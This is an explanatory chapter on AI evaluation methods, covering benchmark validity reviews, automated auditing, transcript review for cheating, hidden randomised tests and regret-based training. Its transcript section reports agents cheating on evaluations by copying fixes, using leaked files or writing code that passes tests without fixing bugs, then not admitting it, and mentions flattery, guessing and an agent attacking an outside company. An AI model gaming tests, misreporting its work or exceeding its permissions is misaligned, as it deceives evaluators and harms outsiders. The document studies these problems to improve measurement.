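Companies know how to raise benchmark scores, though it is expensive. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that they are much less clear on how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models. Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

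*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences found 2,189 that might present a benchmark. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445 for full review.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2 |
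| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4 |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Uses statistics to compare models | 16.0 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10 |

Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere. Even where a benchmark defined its subject, experts would dispute the definition about half the time, as with "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

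1. Define the ability precisely, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Separate the ability from other skills the task happens to need, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability.
4. Explain the limitations of any material taken from older tests.
5. Check for contamination and keep some tasks hidden.
6. Report how uncertain the scores are.
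7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Explain why the score is evidence of the ability.

Developers can easily break the third recommendation by accident. People who write no-calculator maths exams choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses such an exam cannot measure how well a model handles awkward numbers.

A review of this kind could have caught several problems in the eight cases. Studying models' mistakes would have shown that some models guess when they don't know. Separating skill at repairing code from a test's other demands would have raised doubts about tests that require one arbitrary function name. If OpenAI had applied the first recommendation to its release checks as a whole, it might have noticed that none of them covered sycophancy. But a review would not have stopped Meta from testing 27 versions, because the benchmark's design was only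 part of that problem.

Experts also disagree about whether a benchmark meets these standards. When two reviewers each assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which strongly influence development.

Expert reviews take time, so several teams have tried to automate part of the work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that read the instructions, software set-up and grading rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7 percent of them. The rate was 13.2 percent for maths, where answers are easy to check, and 42.2 percent for safety and alignment. The agent also flagged the two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had used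 as its examples, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199.

The agent misses some faults and reports others that may not exist, so people still have to check its results. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had separately fixed 21 faults, and the agent found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Only 58 percent of what it reported on those tasks clearly matched the maintainers' fixes, though some of the rest may have been real faults that the maintainers had missed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports a computing cost of under $15 for five models to audit 50 complex tasks. At that rate, auditing all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost about $150.

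Both kinds of review can become targets. An author can write a paragraph under each of the eight headings without improving the benchmark. A team that keeps rewriting its tasks until an automatic auditor reports no more faults will remove the faults it can detect but may leave others. It would reduce that risk if a different auditor, preferably a person, checked a sample of the final version.

### Reading the transcripts

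A sound task can still produce a misleading score if the model cheats. The *transcript* of an attempt records the model's messages, its commands and their results, so it often shows how the model got its answer. In 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, searched the transcripts of its own agent evaluations for cheating. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Some agents found the answer online or in files the evaluators left behind by mistake. Others satisfied the grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that passed the tests but did not fix the bug.

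CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. This makes sense for measurement, because if a model looks up a repair for any reason, its score no longer shows whether it can write one. The model also gains an unfair advantage over models that follow the instructions.

Asking models whether they cheated would not be a reliable substitute for reading transcripts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, studied several models on hacking tasks and found that all of them tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not consistently admit it when asked, and often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning.

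Transcripts can be far too long for people to read them all. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI recommends having language models flag suspicious attempts for people to check. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, then refined their instructions by looking at the false alarms. The reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, also suggest looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones.

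*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic transcript reviewers with human graders on four kinds of fault, including answers that a model could find without doing the task. For that fault, a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 caught 70 percent of the cases that people had identified and correctly passed 84 percent of the clean transcripts. A reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42 percent of the cases and passed 95 percent of the clean transcripts.

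Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain this fault. The GPT-5.4 reviewer would flag 35 of them, along with 16 percent of the 950 clean ones, or 152. People would then have to read 187 transcripts, far fewer than the full 1,000, but they would miss the other 15 faulty ones.

A clean result is only convincing if the sample is large enough. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts a reviewer must pass without finding a fault before evaluators can rule out a fault rate of 5 percent or more. If the reviewer catches half of all faults, the chance of seeing none in 120 transcripts at that rate is

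(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 120 transcripts are about enough. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand in the same way would take about 6,000. Rare behaviour can still matter, since a single agent that attacks an outside company is one too many.

Of the eight cases, transcript review would have helped most with ExploitGym, where the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Transcripts would also have shown models copying fixes on SWE-bench Pro, and Mohl's reviewers found SWE-bench Verified tasks with unstated requirements. But a transcript cannot show that a score was lucky, and it may not show that a model remembered an answer from training. It also cannot show faults in a grading program that runs after the attempt ends.

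Evaluators who find cheating then have to decide how to prevent it. CAISI stopped giving models internet access on coding tasks. On security tasks it let them keep access to certain sites and software, because blocking legitimate tools could make a model look less capable than it is in real use.

The greatest risk comes from using the reviewer's verdicts as a training reward, because a model might learn either to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the reviewer misses. Developers have good reason to penalise cheating during training, as OpenAI now does, but they then need a separate reviewer to find out which the model has learned.

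### Hidden tests and random draws

Task reviews and transcripts help evaluators improve the tests they have, but some abilities are not on any test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A large number of tasks matter to society, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of them, and the developer may know more. The game has three steps:

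1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters, while the developer wants a high published score. Suppose the developer can build either of these models, and that coding and medicine matter equally:

| Model | Coding score | Medical score | Average |
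|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| All-rounder | 75 | 70 | 72.5 |

If the evaluator publishes a fixed test with only coding tasks, the developer will release the specialist, because it scores 90 instead of 75. Medical skill doesn't affect the score, so the developer loses nothing by neglecting it. New coding questions would not help, because the specialist really is better at coding. Truong and colleagues prove more generally that no fixed published test can guarantee the best model for society if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter.

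Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and draws one at random, and the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a medical task. The expected scores are

- specialist: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69
- all-rounder: 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 70 = 73.5.

The developer now prefers the all-rounder, and would at any probability above about 23 percent. This works even if the evaluator has no medical tasks, as long as the developer doesn't know that.

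The loss to society depends on how far the developer's expectations are from what matters. In the example, the developer expects 70 percent coding and 30 percent medicine, but the right weights are 50 and 50, so 20 percent of the weight is misplaced. Truong and colleagues show that the loss from a single draw is at most 4B times the misplaced share, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task.

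#### How repeated rounds leak information

A leaderboard runs many times, and in the repeated game the developer sees which tasks the evaluator has used. A developer that saw only coding tasks for twenty rounds would probably stop preparing for medicine. If the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds and there are |F| possible tasks, the loss is at most

4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 per round, the limit is 0.04B after one round and 0.36B after ten. After 34 rounds it is 4B × 340/1,340, or slightly more than B. The loss can never be larger than B, so the formula is of no use to the evaluator from then on. With 50 tasks per round, the limit passes B after 7 rounds.

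Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier. The variance of the score falls roughly as 1/k, so the typical error falls as 1/√k. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the evaluator has far more tasks than it uses in a round, the trade-off looks like this:

| Tasks per round | Typical error in the score (points) | Rounds until the bound is useless |
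|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 334 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 34 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4 |

A monthly leaderboard with 50 tasks per round would reach this point in just over six months, and its scores would still be too noisy to separate the leading models.

These figures limit how bad the loss could be but do not predict it. They are also too pessimistic, because the same proof works with 2 in place of 4, which would extend them to about 100 rounds of 10 tasks or 20 rounds of 50. When Truong and colleagues simulated the game with 400 tasks based on a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss stayed below 0.01 over 200 rounds, which is small compared with the models' value to society, mostly between about 0.25 and 0.55.

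#### What developers know

In the other direction, the proof generously assumes that the developer knows every task that matters and starts with a correct estimate of how much each one matters. It also gives that estimate the weight of |F| observations. With 1,000 tasks, the developer is as sure as if it had seen 1,000 examples, so ten new ones barely change its estimate. If the initial estimate were worth only 100 observations, the bound would be useless by the fourth round of 10 tasks.

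Real developers are likely to know less than this about what society needs and more about the evaluator. They can read a benchmark's description, look at its older versions and notice which results customers ask about. If a developer is sure that a secret test covers only coding, secrecy gives it no reason to work on medicine. If an evaluator never finds any medical tasks, developers will eventually realise that the test leaves medicine out, and the evaluator will lose the benefit of their uncertainty.

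Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep looking for gaps, using incident reports, users' complaints and regular audits. In their model, this can bring developers' incentives back towards what society needs, and evaluators who correct gaps faster can reveal more. But finding and adding tasks is slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a broad set of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

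They also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it is hard to use for a leaderboard. With 1,000 possible tasks, scores between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correction rate of 10 percent per round, the formula gives about three tasks, which would leave a typical error of 0.17. The formula adds the variance to the loss for society, as though a unit of each were equally bad. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores would give noise far more weight.

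Hiding the test can also have side effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Keeping part of each benchmark private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further apart on a few. The private portions weighted the tested skills differently, and those weights did not always match what customers needed. The researchers chose many of the simulation's rules themselves and present it as a source of ideas to test, not as a forecast.

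#### Sealed exams

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a stricter kind of hidden test. Each team submits one final model before anyone outside sees the tasks, and the organisers run all the models in the same way. They then publish the tasks and the grading code so others can look for faults. The single submission would have stopped Meta from choosing the best of many scores, and hiding the tasks until then would keep exact answers out of training data. But the tasks can't be reused once they are published, so the organisers have to write and check a new exam each time.

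Hidden tests would have done little to prevent flattery or guessing, since both also raise the score on new questions. In the ExploitGym incident, keeping the grader secret might even have given the agents more to search for.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that a hidden test also becomes a target when its style is predictable, because developers can train on similar tasks. Organisers would make this harder by randomly selecting the types of task as well as the individual questions, but only if they have enough different types.

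### Choosing training levels by regret

Random draws are useful when nobody knows which tasks will reveal a problem. During training, a developer may be able to search for those tasks. In the cheese maze, for example, an agent learned to run to the corner because the cheese was always there. Moving the cheese more often helped, but someone first had to notice that its fixed position was the problem.

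Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to find such levels automatically. They use *regret*, the difference between the best score that any agent could get on a level and the score that this agent gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 levels. An agent that always goes to the corner and never finds the cheese elsewhere scores 990, while an agent that looks for the cheese scores 1,000. Standard training maximises the average score, so it only weakly favours the second agent. But the first agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 0 on the 990 ordinary levels and 1 on each of the other ten. A program that selects levels with high regret will train the agent on those ten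 until the agent learns to find the cheese.

In the *minimax* method, one program chooses levels that make the agent's regret as large as possible, while training changes the agent to make that regret as small as possible. Choosing levels with low scores would work less well, because it would also pick levels that no agent can solve. If walls surround the cheese, every agent scores 0, so the regret is also 0.

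Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can come within the small margin of error that standard training allows. But they also prove that an agent that comes within the same margin on the minimax objective must be nearly as good as possible on any mix of the available levels, including one where the cheese is never in the corner.

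#### The maze experiments

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of small maze:

- The cheese is usually in the corner.
- The cheese is usually on a dish.
- The agent collects keys to open chests. In most training levels keys are scarce, so collecting every key is a good plan, but in the test there are more keys than chests.

In the first and third mazes, standard training worked only when about 10 percent or more of the training levels separated the right goal from the wrong one. In the second maze, about 1 percent was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested succeeded with 1 percent, and some with fewer. The best combination worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

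That combination had an unrealistic advantage, because a separate program solved each maze and supplied the best possible score. Developers usually don't know that score, so the researchers also tried using the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level, which worked less well. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. Its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the program drops a level the agent needs. In the maze with keys and chests, one regret-based method with this estimate did worse than standard training.

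When no training level separated the two goals, the method helped only if the program could produce one by editing existing levels, such as by moving the cheese.

#### Where regret would and would not help

Regret-based training could have fixed the coin problem in CoinRun, and something like it might help with safety training. A program could search for workplace scenarios in which Claude behaves much worse than it could, so that Anthropic wouldn't have to rely on staff to notice that nearly all the safety data came from chat. The search would require a grader that recognises good behaviour in unfamiliar scenarios, and Anthropic's preference model was poor at this. The maze experiments avoided the problem because a program can easily check whether the agent has reached the cheese.

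If the reward is wrong, searching for high regret could make things worse. For a model trained on thumbs-up ratings, high regret means that a different reply would have earned more approval. The program would therefore train the model on conversations where it had not flattered the user enough. Impossible tasks could cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a full score on one attempt at an ExploitGym task and fails honestly on every other attempt. The highest score so far is 1 and the average is close to 0, so the task appears to have high regret. The program would keep choosing it, which would give the agent more chances to learn to cheat.

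AI companies already take a similar risk when they train a model on tasks it rarely passes, so people would need to check how the model achieved its few successes before training it on more tasks like these.

Regret-based training would be expensive for large models, because developers would have to create many levels, run each one repeatedly and estimate the best possible score. A computer can generate mazes almost for free, but a realistic office or coding task may cost hundreds of dollars. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only small agents in mazes, so their results do not show whether the benefits would justify the cost for a language model.
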